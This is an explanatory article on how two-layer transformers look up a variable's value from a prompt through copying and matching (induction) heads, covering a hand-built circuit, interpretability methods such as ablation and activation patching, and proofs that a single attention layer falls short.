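# Copying and matching heads in two-layer transformers: how a model looks up a variable's value in its prompt

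## Looking up a value stated in the prompt, and the parts of a transformer that do it

A language model that receives the text "A=1 B=2 A=" should continue it with "1". Most language models today are transformers, which are neural networks that take in text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or single characters) and output a score for each token that could come next. A transformer's weights are numbers that hold what it learned in training and stay fixed while it runs. They can hold the fact that Paris is the capital of France, which is the same in every text. But the value of A depends on the prompt, and after "B=1 A=2 A=" the right answer is "2", so the model has to find the value in the prompt.

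A binding pairs a variable with a value, as A=1 pairs A with 1. In the lookup task, a prompt states several bindings and then names one of the variables, and the model must output that variable's value. Chen and Zou (2024), in *What Can Transformer Learn with Varying Depth?*, call this in-context question answering and design their data so that memorising pairs doesn't help. They draw some variables and some values, pair them in every possible way, and ask for the value of one variable. With 100 variables, 100 values and two bindings per prompt, there are (100·99)·(100·99)·2 = 196,020,000 prompts, and every variable appears with every value equally often across them.

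Researchers write the task in several formats of varying difficulty. The simplest is "A 1 B 2 A", which *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) calls associative recall. Each value comes right after its variable, and the model answers at the final "A", the token it has to look up. Chen and Zou add a separator, as in "A=1 B=2 A=". This puts the value two tokens after its variable, and the model answers at the final "=", which is the same token whichever variable is being looked up. Information about the final "A" therefore also has to reach that "=". In ordinary sentences, such as "Alice is tall. Bob is friendly. Bob is", the person is the variable and the trait is the value. The distance between them can vary, and a name may take up more than one token.

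### Embeddings, the residual stream and the causal mask

A transformer first replaces each token with a vector, its embedding. This vector had 512 numbers in the original transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) built for translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. A token has the same embedding wherever it stands, so the model needs a separate signal for token order, the positional encoding. Vaswani and colleagues add a pattern of sines and cosines to each embedding. They chose this pattern because a shift by a fixed number of positions is then a simple linear operation. Chen and Zou use a cruder encoding that is easier to calculate with. It is a list with a 1 in the slot for the token's position and zeros elsewhere, which they stack underneath the embedding instead of adding it.

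Each position in a transformer has a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel between layers. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, so layers can write in different directions without overwriting each other. What one layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it. For lookup, this means the vector at the position of "1" can hold both the token 1 and, in other directions, a record that A came just before it.

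A standard transformer alternates attention layers with feed-forward layers (MLPs), which process each position separately. Only the attention layers move information from one position to another. Much of the research on lookup leaves out the MLPs.

Attention in a language model runs in one direction only. Since the model has to predict each token from what precedes it, a causal mask stops every position from reading later ones. That settles where a model can record a binding. In "A 1 B 2 A" the first A comes before the 1, so nothing about the 1 can ever arrive at that A. The 1 can receive information about the A, though, so variable and value have to come together at the value's position or somewhere after it. (Chen and Zou's theoretical model has no causal mask, and there information can also travel backwards.)

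### One attention head in small numbers

An attention layer consists of several heads that work side by side. Each head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, which give every position a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The value vectors have nothing to do with the values of the lookup task; the shared word is an accident. With the vectors of all positions stacked into $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the head computes

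$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}+M\right)V.$$

The formula comes from Vaswani and colleagues, with the mask written as a separate term $M$, as in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). $M$ is 0 where a position may read and −∞ where it may not. The product $QK^{\top}$ contains the dot product of every query vector with every key vector, which measures how well the two match. The softmax exponentiates the scores in each row and divides each result by the row's total, giving weights that add up to 1. The number $d_k$ is the length of a query or key vector. Longer vectors tend to have larger dot products, and without the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ these would push the softmax into a range where training hardly changes the model's parameters.

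For example, suppose a head with $d_k=4$ that attends one position back processes the three tokens "A 1 B". Its key vectors are (1,0,0,0), (0,1,0,0) and (0,0,1,0), its query vectors are (0,0,0,0), (6,0,0,0) and (0,6,0,0), and its value vectors are (2,0), (0,2) and (2,2). At the position of "1", the dot products are 6, 0 and 0. Dividing by $\sqrt{4}=2$ gives 3, 0 and 0, and the mask changes the last score to −∞ because B comes after "1". Since $e^3$ is about 20.1 and $e^0$ is 1, the weight on A is 20.1/21.1, or about 0.95, and the weight on "1" is about 0.05. The output is 0.95·(2,0) + 0.05·(0,2), or roughly (1.9, 0.1).

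| Position | Scaled scores for A, 1, B | Weights on A, 1, B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, −∞, −∞ | 1, 0, 0 | (2.0, 0.0) |
| 1 | 3, 0, −∞ | 0.95, 0.05, 0 | (1.9, 0.1) |
| B | 0, 3, 0 | 0.045, 0.91, 0.045 | (0.2, 1.9) |

A fourth matrix, $W_O$, maps each output back to the full width of the residual stream, and the layer adds the result to the stream. The residual stream at the position of "1" now contains something close to A's value vector in addition to the embedding of "1".

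If A's value vector were (5,5) instead of (2,0), the last column of the table would change but the attention weights would not. The query and key vectors determine where a head looks, and the value vectors determine what it moves. Elhage and colleagues base their analysis on separating these two jobs. The attention weights depend on the residual stream only through the product $W_Q^{\top}W_K$, and what the head moves depends on it only through $W_OW_V$. In their thought experiment, you run a one-layer, attention-only model once, save its attention weights, then run it again with those weights frozen. The output of the second run is a linear function of the tokens.

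### How a later head builds on an earlier one

The outputs of heads in the same layer are added together. A head in a later layer can do more because it reads a residual stream that earlier heads have written to. Elhage and colleagues call this composition and distinguish three cases, depending on whether the earlier output feeds into the later head's query, key or value vectors.

Key vectors matter most for lookup. Suppose an earlier head puts all its attention on the preceding token. The later head's key vector at position $j$ is then

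$$k_j = W_K\,(x_j + W_OW_V\,x_{j-1}),$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream before the earlier head has written anything, $W_OW_V$ belongs to the earlier head and $W_K$ to the later one. The second term describes a position by its neighbour. In "A 1 B 2 A" it gives the "1" a key vector that reflects A, and a query vector made from the final A can fit it. Composition through query vectors does the corresponding thing on the other side. It is how the final "=" of "A=1 B=2 A=" can come to have a query vector that reflects A. Composition through value vectors leaves the attention pattern alone and chains two movements of information into one longer movement.

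Elhage and colleagues also measured composition by comparing the size of the product of two heads' matrices with the sizes of the matrices themselves. In the two-layer model they studied, one first-layer head seemed to account for nearly all of the composition. They later found a bug in the library they had used to make the diagram of this result. In the corrected diagram, that head matters as much as before, but two of the later heads also draw on another head that attends to the last several tokens.

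A copying head is a first-layer head that writes information about one token at another token's position. The copying head in the table above is specifically a previous-token head, because it reads the token just before. A matching head sits in a later layer, attends to positions where the copied information agrees with its query vector, and reads out the value there. A copying head followed by a matching head forms the copy-and-match circuit.

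An induction head is a matching head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it, so after "A B … A" it raises the score of B. Elhage and colleagues introduced the term in 2021, and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains it by analogy with inductive reasoning, where we infer that B will probably follow A again because it did before. The term is used a bit loosely, and *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) applies it to both layers together. An induction head with a previous-token head below it is enough for "A 1 B 2 A" but not for "A=1 B=2 A=", because at the last "=" a pure induction head would match both earlier equals signs, one followed by 1 and the other by 2, with no basis for favoring either.

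### Four kinds of evidence

The strictest way to show that a transformer can do lookups like this is to write down the weights and prove that they give the right answer on every prompt. Chen and Zou do this for two attention layers with one head each. Their construction shows that a solution exists, but it doesn't show whether training would find it. They state that the ability they prove is a property of the architecture, independent of the training process.

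The easiest evidence to get from a trained model is an attention map, which plots the weights in the third column of the table, with one row per position. A dark square where "1" reads from A suggests a copying head. But a token with a large weight and a tiny value vector adds almost nothing to the head's output. The first token of a text, for example, often receives a lot of attention but contributes little. According to Elhage and colleagues, an induction head that finds no match attends to the first token and does nothing. *Contribution Weights* (2026) splits a token's contribution into its attention weight, the relative size of its value vector, and how well that vector lines up with the head's output. An attention map shows only the weight. It also doesn't show why a head attends where it does, so you can't tell from an induction head's map that the head depends on a previous-token head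 one layer down.

Ablation is a stronger test because it intervenes on the model. The experimenter overwrites a component with zeros or its average activation and sees which behaviour suffers. This is easy to implement incorrectly. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, ablated all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, one at a time. The task was close to lookup, with a prompt that gave four words, a full stop and the first three words again, and the model had to supply the fourth. An existing piece of code zeroed a slice of the layer's output after $W_O$ had mixed the heads. Its results were almost uncorrelated with those of a correct ablation (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

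In the correct version, zeroing one of the top five heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, against 0.029 for heads picked at random, on prompts that had not been used to choose the heads. Huang could not show that the effect was specific to copying. The comparison with an arithmetic task gave p = 0.078, and a larger run gave p = 0.274. The model may well need these heads for all sorts of text, and Huang does not claim that they perform induction. Another problem is that zeroing a head produces activations that never occurred in training.

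Ablation can also understate a head's role. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes three heads in GPT-2 small that help supply "Mary" after "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Removing all three changes the model's margin in favour of the right name by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups too does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. The ablation appears to trigger this compensation, but *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues, from a single true-or-false task, that the compensating connection already existed and the ablation only releases it. Either way, a head with a small ablation effect may still be supplying the answer in the intact model.

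Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a different prompt, which makes it possible to ask what information a component carries. To adapt the recipe of Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, to the lookup task:

1. Run the model on "A=3 B=2 A=" and save one head's output at the last position.
2. Run it on "A=1 B=2 A=", overwriting that head's output with the saved one.
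3. See whether the answer moves from 1 towards 3.

If it does, the head's output carries the value. Saving the activation from "A=1 B=2 B=" instead traces different information, because that prompt changes the variable being looked up.

Patching an activation from an intact prompt into a corrupted one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer, and the reverse tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results when one head depends on another's output. A matching head's output from the intact run already reflects what the copying head contributed, so restoring it alone can bring the answer back and make the copying head look irrelevant. Patching the copying head's corrupted activation into an intact run shows that the answer depends on it.

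Activation patching measures only the effects of what differs between the prompts used, and backup heads obscure its results as they do those of ablation. Zhang and Nanda, in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), found that the choice of metric and corruption method can change the conclusion. To show that a matching head reads what a copying head wrote, an experimenter has to patch only the path between them, leaving what the copying head sends to other components unchanged.

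## A hand-built two-layer circuit that copies and then matches

Chen and Zou chose weights for their two attention layers that are nearly all zeros and ones, so you can trace "A=1 B=2 A=" through the whole model by hand. Spaces don't count as tokens here, so the prompt has eight positions, numbered 0 to 7.

Suppose the only variables are A and B and the only values are 1 and 2. Each position is a column of the input matrix $H^{(0)}$, and five rows are enough to say which token stands there:

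| Row | A | = | 1 | B | = | 2 | A | = |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| variable A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| variable B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| equals sign | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| value 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| value 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The eight rows below these encode the position. They form an identity matrix, and its column $p_t$ marks position $t$. The full matrix has 13 rows.

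Both layers compute

$$H^{(l+1)}=H^{(l)}+W_VH^{(l)}\,\sigma\!\left(H^{(l)\top}W_{QK}H^{(l)}\right),$$

where $W_{QK}$ combines the query and key matrices. The function σ is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone. It takes the place of the softmax, so the attention weights don't have to add up to 1. Column $t$ of the σ matrix lists how much position $t$ takes from every position. Chen and Zou set $W_V$ to the identity in both layers, which means that a head moves whole columns unchanged.

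### First layer: adding up each binding

The first layer ignores the tokens. Its $W_{QK}$ is zero except in the 8×8 corner where position rows meet position rows. Because the position rows of $H^{(0)}$ form an identity matrix, the attention weights come out equal to whatever numbers stand in that corner, as long as none is negative. For this prompt the corner is

$$\alpha^{(1)}=\begin{pmatrix}S_3&0&0\\0&S_3&0\\0&0&S_2\end{pmatrix},\qquad S_3=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&1\\1&0&1\\1&1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad S_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

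Each position takes one copy of every other column in its block, and the blocks are "A=1", "B=2" and the final "A=". The diagonal is zero because the residual stream already holds the position's own token. After the layer, every column is the sum of its block:

| Row | A | = | 1 | B | = | 2 | A | = |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| variable A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| variable B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
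| equals sign | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| value 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| value 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *score from position 7* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The column for "1" now also contains A, which binds the value to its variable. The column for the last "=" contains A as well, so the variable to look up is available at the position where the model has to answer.

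### Second layer: matching on the variable

In the second layer, $W_{QK}$ is the identity on the two variable rows and zero everywhere else. The score between two positions is then the dot product of their variable rows, which is 1 if they hold the same variable and 0 if they don't. The bottom line of the table gives the scores from position 7. Five columns score 1, three in the matching block and two in the final block.

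Position 7 adds these five columns to what it already had. In the five token rows this gives

$$(1,0,1,0,0)+3\,(1,0,1,1,0)+2\,(1,0,1,0,0)=(6,0,6,3,0).$$

In Chen and Zou's notation, where $q_0$ is the first variable and $a_0$ its value, the last column ends as $[6q_0;\,6;\,3a_0;\,3(p_0+p_1+p_2)+3(p_6+p_7)]$. The value has the coefficient 3 because only the matching block contains one. A final classifier matrix copies out the value rows, finds 3 for "1" and 0 for "2", and the model outputs "1". (The last line of their proof prints the answer as $a_1$, but by their own indexing it is $a_0$.)

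This calculation works the same way for any variable and any number of other bindings. Chen and Zou never use a variable twice in the same prompt, so exactly one block matches and the others contribute zero. With 100 variables, 100 values and two bindings, the matrix has 201 token rows and 8 position rows, and one set of weights gives the correct answer for every possible prompt.

### Which assumptions matter

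The proof assumes one-hot tokens and positions, ReLU attention, no feed-forward layers, no causal mask and a fixed format. Some of these assumptions are easy to remove.

The exact zeros come from the ReLU. With a softmax in the second layer, a score of 0 still gets some weight. The five matching columns of the example would get a weight of about 0.164 each and the other three about 0.060, so "1" would receive 0.49 and "2" would receive 0.18. That's still the right answer, but the circuit can fail when a value repeats. In "A=1 B=2 C=2 D=2 A=", the three blocks containing 2 together outweigh the one containing 1, because a score of 1 gets only $e\approx2.72$ times the weight of a score of 0. Chen and Zou's data never repeat a value within a prompt, so this can't happen there. Multiplying $W_{QK}$ by a constant fixes the problem. With a factor of 5, a match gets 148 times the weight of a non-match.

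The circuit still works with a causal mask. The first A no longer receives information from the 1, but position 7 still scores 1 on the same five columns. Only one of those columns now holds a value, and the final column becomes $[6q_0;\,4;\,a_0;\ldots]$, from which the classifier still reads off $a_0$. So the backward transfers in the original construction are redundant, and so are some of the forward ones.

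### The copies a causal model needs

The answer depends on only two kinds of transfer in the first layer. Each value's position must copy the variable from two places back, so that the value can be looked up by that variable. The final "=" must copy the variable just before it, which is the variable to search for.

| | A | = | 1 | B | = | 2 | A | = |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| token one back | – | A | = | 1 | B | = | 2 | A |
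| token two back | – | – | A | = | 1 | B | = | 2 |
| *score from the last position* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose one first-layer head copies the token one position back and another copies the token two positions back, each into its own part of the residual stream. The matching head then compares the last position's "one back" entry with every position's "two back" entry. The entries match only at the position of the 1. The matching head uses the first-layer heads' outputs in both its query and key vectors, so the circuit combines query and key composition.

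In "A 1 B 2 A" the previous-token head's copy is enough, because the last token is itself the variable to look for.

A single head could also make both copies if its attention depended on absolute position, as it does in Chen and Zou's head. It would attend two tokens back from positions 2 and 5, and one token back from position 7. But the weights would then work for only one prompt layout.

### The weights as sums of outer products

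One-hot vectors make the arithmetic easy, but they need a separate row for every token and every position. A trained model spreads each token over many coordinates, so the weights of the same circuit look different. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) covers both cases by treating a weight matrix as an associative memory, which stores pairs of vectors as a sum of outer products.

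The outer product $ab^\top$ of two vectors is the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $a_ib_j$. If a head uses it as its query-key matrix, the score between a query position $x$ and a key position $y$ is

$$x^\top(ab^\top)y=(x\cdot a)(b\cdot y),$$

which is large only if $x$ contains $a$ and $y$ contains $b$. The matrix stores the rule "from $a$, attend to $b$". Adding several outer products stores several rules, and if the vectors are orthogonal the rules don't interfere.

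Chen and Zou's matrices have this form. The identity on the variable rows is $e_Ae_A^\top+e_Be_B^\top$, where $e_v$ is the embedding of token $v$. It stores "from A, attend to A" and "from B, attend to B". Their first-layer pattern is the sum of $p_tp_s^\top$ over all pairs of different positions in the same block.

For "A 1 B 2 A", the weights of Bietti and colleagues amount to the following:

$$W_{QK}^{(1)}=\sum_t p_t\,p_{t-1}^\top,\qquad W_{QK}^{(2)}=\sum_{v}e_v\,(Re_v)^\top,\qquad W_{OV}^{(2)}=\sum_{w}u_w\,e_w^\top.$$

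The first matrix makes every position attend to the one before it. $R$ is the product $W_OW_V$ of that copying head, and it turns the embedding $e_A$ into a different vector $Re_A$, which means "the token before me was A". The second matrix makes a position that holds A attend to positions that hold $Re_A$. The third replaces the embedding of the token found there with its output vector $u_w$, which raises that token's score in the prediction. (Bietti and colleagues insert another random matrix in this last step, and their output matrix undoes it.)

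$R$ has to keep the copied token apart from the position's own token. If $R$ were the identity, the final A would match the first A just as well as it matches the 1. Almost any $R$ works, because multiplying a long vector by a random matrix of suitable scale gives a vector of about the same length that is nearly orthogonal to the original. Bietti and colleagues therefore leave this part of their model at its random starting values.

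The version for "A=1 B=2 A=" needs two copying heads, with matrices $R_1$ and $R_2$:

$$W_{QK}^{(1a)}=\sum_t p_t\,p_{t-1}^\top,\qquad W_{QK}^{(1b)}=\sum_t p_t\,p_{t-2}^\top,\qquad W_{QK}^{(2)}=\sum_{v}(R_1e_v)(R_2e_v)^\top.$$

At the last position, the residual stream contains $R_1e_A$ because A is one position back. The term for A in the third matrix turns this into a query that matches $R_2e_A$, which only the position of "1" contains. With a softmax, each query-key matrix also needs a scaling factor. In the second layer, a single match among eight positions gets an attention weight of 0.28 without scaling and 0.95 with a factor of 5.

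The formulas have a small flaw at the start of the prompt. The first token has no predecessor, so under a causal mask the softmax puts all of its attention on itself. In "A 1 B 2 A", the first A therefore ends up containing $Re_A$, as though another A had come before it. The final A then matches both the first A and the 1, and the head raises the scores of "A" and "1" equally. Restricting the sum in $W_{OV}^{(2)}$ to values fixes this, because attention to a variable then adds nothing to the output.

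Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, simplify the same construction for their theoretical analysis by dropping the first layer. They feed the model $e_{z_t}+\tilde e_{z_{t-1}}$ at each position $t$, where $z_t$ is the token at that position and $\tilde e$ is a second set of embeddings, orthogonal to the first. One attention layer is then enough to find the answer, because the input already contains the copy of the previous token that the first layer would have made.

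### A version with hard attention

*The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) collects recipes for programming transformers by hand, including one for an induction head. This recipe follows the same plan but uses hard attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring position, or on the rightmost one if several tie.

Yang and colleagues also find the previous position more cheaply than with one-hot vectors. Give each position $j$ the two numbers $j$ and $j^2$, and let position $i$ score position $j$ as

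$$2(i-1)j-j^2.$$

This score is highest at $j=i-1$. For example, from position 7, the scores for positions 5, 6 and 7 are 35, 36 and 35. Replacing $i-1$ with $i-2$ gives the second copying head that "A=1" needs. The number of coordinates no longer grows with prompt length, but their values still do.

Real transformers use a softmax, so Yang and colleagues work out how much to scale the attention scores to bring it close enough to hard attention. If the best score exceeds all others by at least γ and there are at most $N$ positions, multiplying the scores by $\ln(8N)/\gamma$ keeps a retrieved 0 or 1 within 1/4 of its true value, and a feed-forward layer can then round it to exactly 0 or 1. With γ = 1, the factor is 4.2 for 8 positions and 9.0 for 1,000. Long prompts are therefore not much of a problem in themselves, provided the gap between the best score and the others stays wide.

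### What breaks the circuit

When a variable is assigned more than once, Chen and Zou's model in effect returns the most frequent value, whereas most programming languages would use the latest. In "A=1 A=2 A=", all eight columns score 1, and the value rows end as 3 for "1" and 3 for "2". The second layer does not use order, so it cannot break the tie. In "A=1 A=2 A=1 A=", the rows end as 6 for "1" and 3 for "2".

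Yang and colleagues give a separate recipe for each rule. In their example string ACABDACDCA, the second-to-last letter is C, and the earlier Cs were followed once by A and once by D. The most-recent rule predicts D, while the most-frequent rule breaks the tie alphabetically and predicts A. The most-frequent rule needs more than copying and matching, since its recipe counts every pair of letters and then compares the counts in a feed-forward layer.

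You can implement the most-recent rule without hard attention by adding a small bonus to each score that grows with position, but a softmax then requires a large scaling factor. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, a bonus of $j/2000$ at position $j$ is small enough that a late non-match never beats an early match. The scores of two assignments of A three tokens apart then differ by only 0.0015. Putting 90% of the weight on the later one requires a scaling factor of about 1,500, compared with about 9 when A occurs only once.

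Similar embeddings can make the lookup return the wrong value. If the embeddings of A and B have a dot product of 0.2 instead of 0, looking up A also returns a fifth of B's value. That's harmless with two bindings. But if all the variables overlap this much and six others share the value 2, Chen and Zou's model outputs "2", because 6 × 0.2 is more than 1. Differences in length can cause an error with just one other variable. If A is (1, 0) and B is (2, 1), the dot product of A with B is 2 but the dot product of A with itself is only 1, so looking up A returns B's value. Under a softmax, overlap narrows the gap between the scores, so two variables with a dot product of 0.9 need ten times as much scaling as two orthogonal ones.

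Large embeddings mostly avoid this if nothing pushes them together. Two random vectors with 128 coordinates and length 1 typically have a dot product of around 0.09 in size, and this shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of coordinates. Yang and colleagues give a bound by which a million random vectors fit into 2,786 coordinates with all pairwise dot products at most 1/4, with a one-in-a-million chance of failure. Trained embeddings aren't random, though, and tokens with related meanings may well lie close together.

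Chen and Zou's first layer uses only positions, so the circuit can fail when the prompt's format changes. Adding a start-of-text token at the front and dropping the final "=" keeps the prompt at eight tokens but changes the blocks to "start A =", "1 B =" and "2 A". The last position now holds both A and 2. It matches the first block, which contains no value, and its own block, which contains the wrong one, so the model outputs "2" with a score of 3 to 0.

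The version with two copying heads still works with a start token, because the heads look back one and two positions wherever they are in the prompt. It does need the final "=", because without it the last position would look one back and find a 2 instead of a variable. It also fails whenever the distance between variable and value changes. In "Alice is very tall", the word two places before "tall" is "is", not "Alice". A copying head for ordinary sentences would have to find the variable by its content rather than its distance.

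In "A=1 B=2 C=", C has no binding, so no block matches, and Chen and Zou's value rows are all zero. A softmax head must still attend somewhere. Without a match, its scores are all equal, so it spreads its weight evenly and raises "1" and "2" by the same amount.

If a prompt contains "A=B" and "B=1", one round of copying and matching gets from A to B but not to 1. Each step in this chain is called a hop. Chen and Zou suggest that six layers could copy and match three times in a row, but they don't prove it.

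A feed-forward layer can interfere even when both heads work perfectly. Bietti and colleagues add one that stores how often each token generally follows each other token. If A is usually followed by 3, this layer raises the score of "3" at the final A of "A 1 B 2 A" while the matching head raises the score of "1", and the residual stream adds the two contributions. When the variables are known in advance, Bietti and colleagues leave them out of the feed-forward layer's sum. If any token can serve as a variable, this isn't possible, and the answer depends on which contribution is larger.

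### What a construction proves

Chen and Zou's theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show that theirs are the only ones. The block sums, the two copying heads and the hard-attention recipe all solve the same task with different matrices. A trained model could contain any of them, a blend, or a solution nobody has described.

The theorem doesn't show that training finds any of them. For their experiments on lookup, Chen and Zou set the first layer's query-key matrix to the constructed pattern before training, after finding that even transformers with enough layers could struggle from a random start. The theorem also gives only an upper bound on the number of layers needed. It shows that two layers are enough, but proving that one is too few requires an argument about every possible choice of weights in a one-layer model.

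## Proofs that a single attention layer falls short

Chen and Zou give four short prompts and prove that no one-layer model of the kind they study can answer all four correctly. In *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) instead prove an upper bound on how much information one layer can bring to the last position.

### Four prompts that cancel out

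The four prompts use two variables, a and b, and two values, x and y:

| Output | Prompt | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| $o_0$ | a=x b=y a= | x |
| $o_1$ | a=y b=x b= | x |
| $o_2$ | a=y b=x a= | y |
| $o_3$ | a=x b=y b= | y |

The first two prompts form one pair and the last two form another. Each pair has one x and one y in third place, one x and one y in sixth place, and one a and one b in seventh place. All four prompts are identical everywhere else, so you can't tell the two pairs apart just by counting the tokens at each position.

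A single layer of ReLU attention can't do much more than count. Its output at the last position is

$$o=W\Big(h+\sum_j c_j(t_j)\Big),$$

where $h$ is the vector of the final "=", $t_j$ is the token at position $j$, $c_j(t_j)$ is everything the heads take from that token, and $W$ is the linear classifier. Each $c_j(t_j)$ depends on one token, its position and the final "=", but not on any other token. Adding heads changes the numbers in $c_j$ but leaves the sum in this form. Because the two pairs hold the same tokens at the same positions, any such model satisfies

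$$o_0+o_1=o_2+o_3.$$

Let the margin of each output be the score of x minus the score of y. If all four answers are right, the margins of $o_0$ and $o_1$ are positive and those of $o_2$ and $o_3$ are negative. But the first two margins must have the same sum as the last two, so at least one answer is wrong and accuracy on these prompts can't exceed 3/4.

The same cap applies to the full set of two-binding prompts described earlier. With 100 variables and 100 values, the 196,020,000 prompts split into 49,005,000 groups of this kind, and a one-layer model gets at least one prompt in each group wrong. The one-layer models that Chen and Zou trained did far worse, performing like random guessing.

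### How many softmax heads it takes

With a softmax, the attention weights depend on each other because they have to add up to 1. Each head then contributes a fraction $s/D$ to the margin, where $D$ is the softmax total. Both $s$ and $D$ are still sums with one term per position. Chen and Zou state that their theorem also holds for a single softmax head, and they leave the case of several heads to future work.

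In the single-head case, multiplying the margin by $D$ doesn't change its sign, because $D$ is positive. The result is again a sum of one-position terms, so the four prompts lead to the same contradiction. Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026), in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, use this step to determine what happens with more heads. With $k$ heads, clearing all the denominators leaves a sum of products with $k$ factors each. Every factor depends on one position, so each product depends on at most $k$ positions.

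They apply this to parity, which is 1 if an odd number of input bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. Suppose $k$ heads have to compute the parity of $k+1$ bits. Every product then leaves out at least one bit. If we add up the products over all inputs, with a plus sign for even parity and a minus sign for odd parity, the total is 0, because flipping the missing bit changes the sign but not the product. A correct model would have to give a positive total, so $k$ heads can't compute $(k+1)$-bit parity at any width or precision. Rajaraman and colleagues also construct $k$ heads that do compute $k$-bit parity.

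The four prompts amount to a parity of two bits. One bit is whether the values come in the order x, y or y, x, and the other is whether the prompt asks for a or b. Two softmax heads should therefore be enough, and it is easy to build them:

- Seen from the last "=", the first head gives a score of 5 to the first value, a score of 10 to the token in seventh place if it is b, and 0 to everything else.
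- The second head gives a score of 5 to the second value and a score of 10 to the token in seventh place if it is a.
- Only values contribute to either head's output.

When the question is about a, the first head puts about 95% of its attention weight on the first value. When the question is about b, the b in the question takes most of the weight, and the first value gets under 1%. The second head does the reverse, so the two together output the right value. The softmax acts as a switch here, which ReLU attention lacks. *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* describes a related proof by Viswanathan, in which two heads compute the exclusive-or of two bits, one acting roughly as an AND gate and the other as an OR gate.

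The same 2026 paper cites a result that one attention layer can't compute the parity of arbitrarily many bits, even when a ReLU network of fixed size follows it.

These two heads rely on variable a always coming before b. If the prompt may also start with b, there are eight prompts, and the order becomes a third bit. The answer is then the parity of three bits, which three heads can compute but two can't. For lookup, this argument can't go beyond three bits, because only three tokens determine the answer: the variable asked for, its earlier occurrence and the value bound to it. Ruling out a layer with many softmax heads takes an argument about the number of bindings.

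### A limit on how much one layer can carry

Sanford and colleagues get this from a puzzle called INDEX. Alice has a string of $k$ bits, $f_1,\dots,f_k$, and Bob has a number $i^*$ between 1 and $k$. Alice sends Bob one message without knowing his number, and Bob must then name the bit $f_{i^*}$. Her message must be at least $k$ bits long. If it were shorter, there would be fewer possible messages than strings, so two different strings would share a message. Bob would then give the same answer for both strings at a position where they differ, and he would be wrong about one of them.

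A lookup prompt can hold both players' inputs. The prompt alternates between Bob's tokens and Alice's bits and ends in a question mark:

$$e_1,f_1,e_2,f_2,\dots,e_k,f_k,?$$

Bob sets $e_{i^*}$ to "?" and all his other tokens to 0. If Alice has 1011 and Bob has the number 3, the prompt is "0 1 0 0 ? 1 0 1 ?". An induction head finds the earlier question mark and predicts the token after it, which is Alice's third bit.

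Suppose a one-layer transformer gets every such prompt right. Each of its heads computes a weighted average at the last position, which splits into Alice's part and Bob's part:

$$Y=\frac{A+B}{Z_A+Z_B}.$$

Here $A$ is the sum of the value vectors at Alice's positions, each multiplied by the exponential of its attention score, and $Z_A$ is the sum of those exponentials. $B$ and $Z_B$ are the corresponding sums over Bob's positions and the final question mark. Alice can calculate $A$ and $Z_A$ alone, because the scores at her positions depend only on her bits, their positions and the question mark.

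For each head, she sends Bob the average $A/Z_A$ and the number $\log Z_A$. Bob recovers $A$ and $Z_A$, adds his own part and runs the rest of the model. Sending $A$ directly could take many more bits because the exponentials can be huge, whereas the average is never larger than the largest value vector. Sanford and colleagues show that rounding both quantities to $3p$ bits keeps the error in $Y$ below $2^{-p}$, which is accurate enough for a model with $p$ bits of precision.

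With $h$ heads and width $m$, the message takes at most $C\,hmp$ bits for some constant $C$. It also has to contain at least $k=(n-1)/2$ bits, where $n$ is the length of the prompt. Therefore

$$hmp\ \ge\ \frac{n-1}{2C}.$$

Doubling the length of the prompt doubles the size of the smallest possible one-layer model. Two layers need only a constant number of heads, constant width and a precision that grows with $\log n$. The bound does not apply to two layers because the first layer copies Bob's token $e_i$ to the position of $f_i$. The score at that position then depends on both inputs, so Alice can no longer add up her part without knowing Bob's number.

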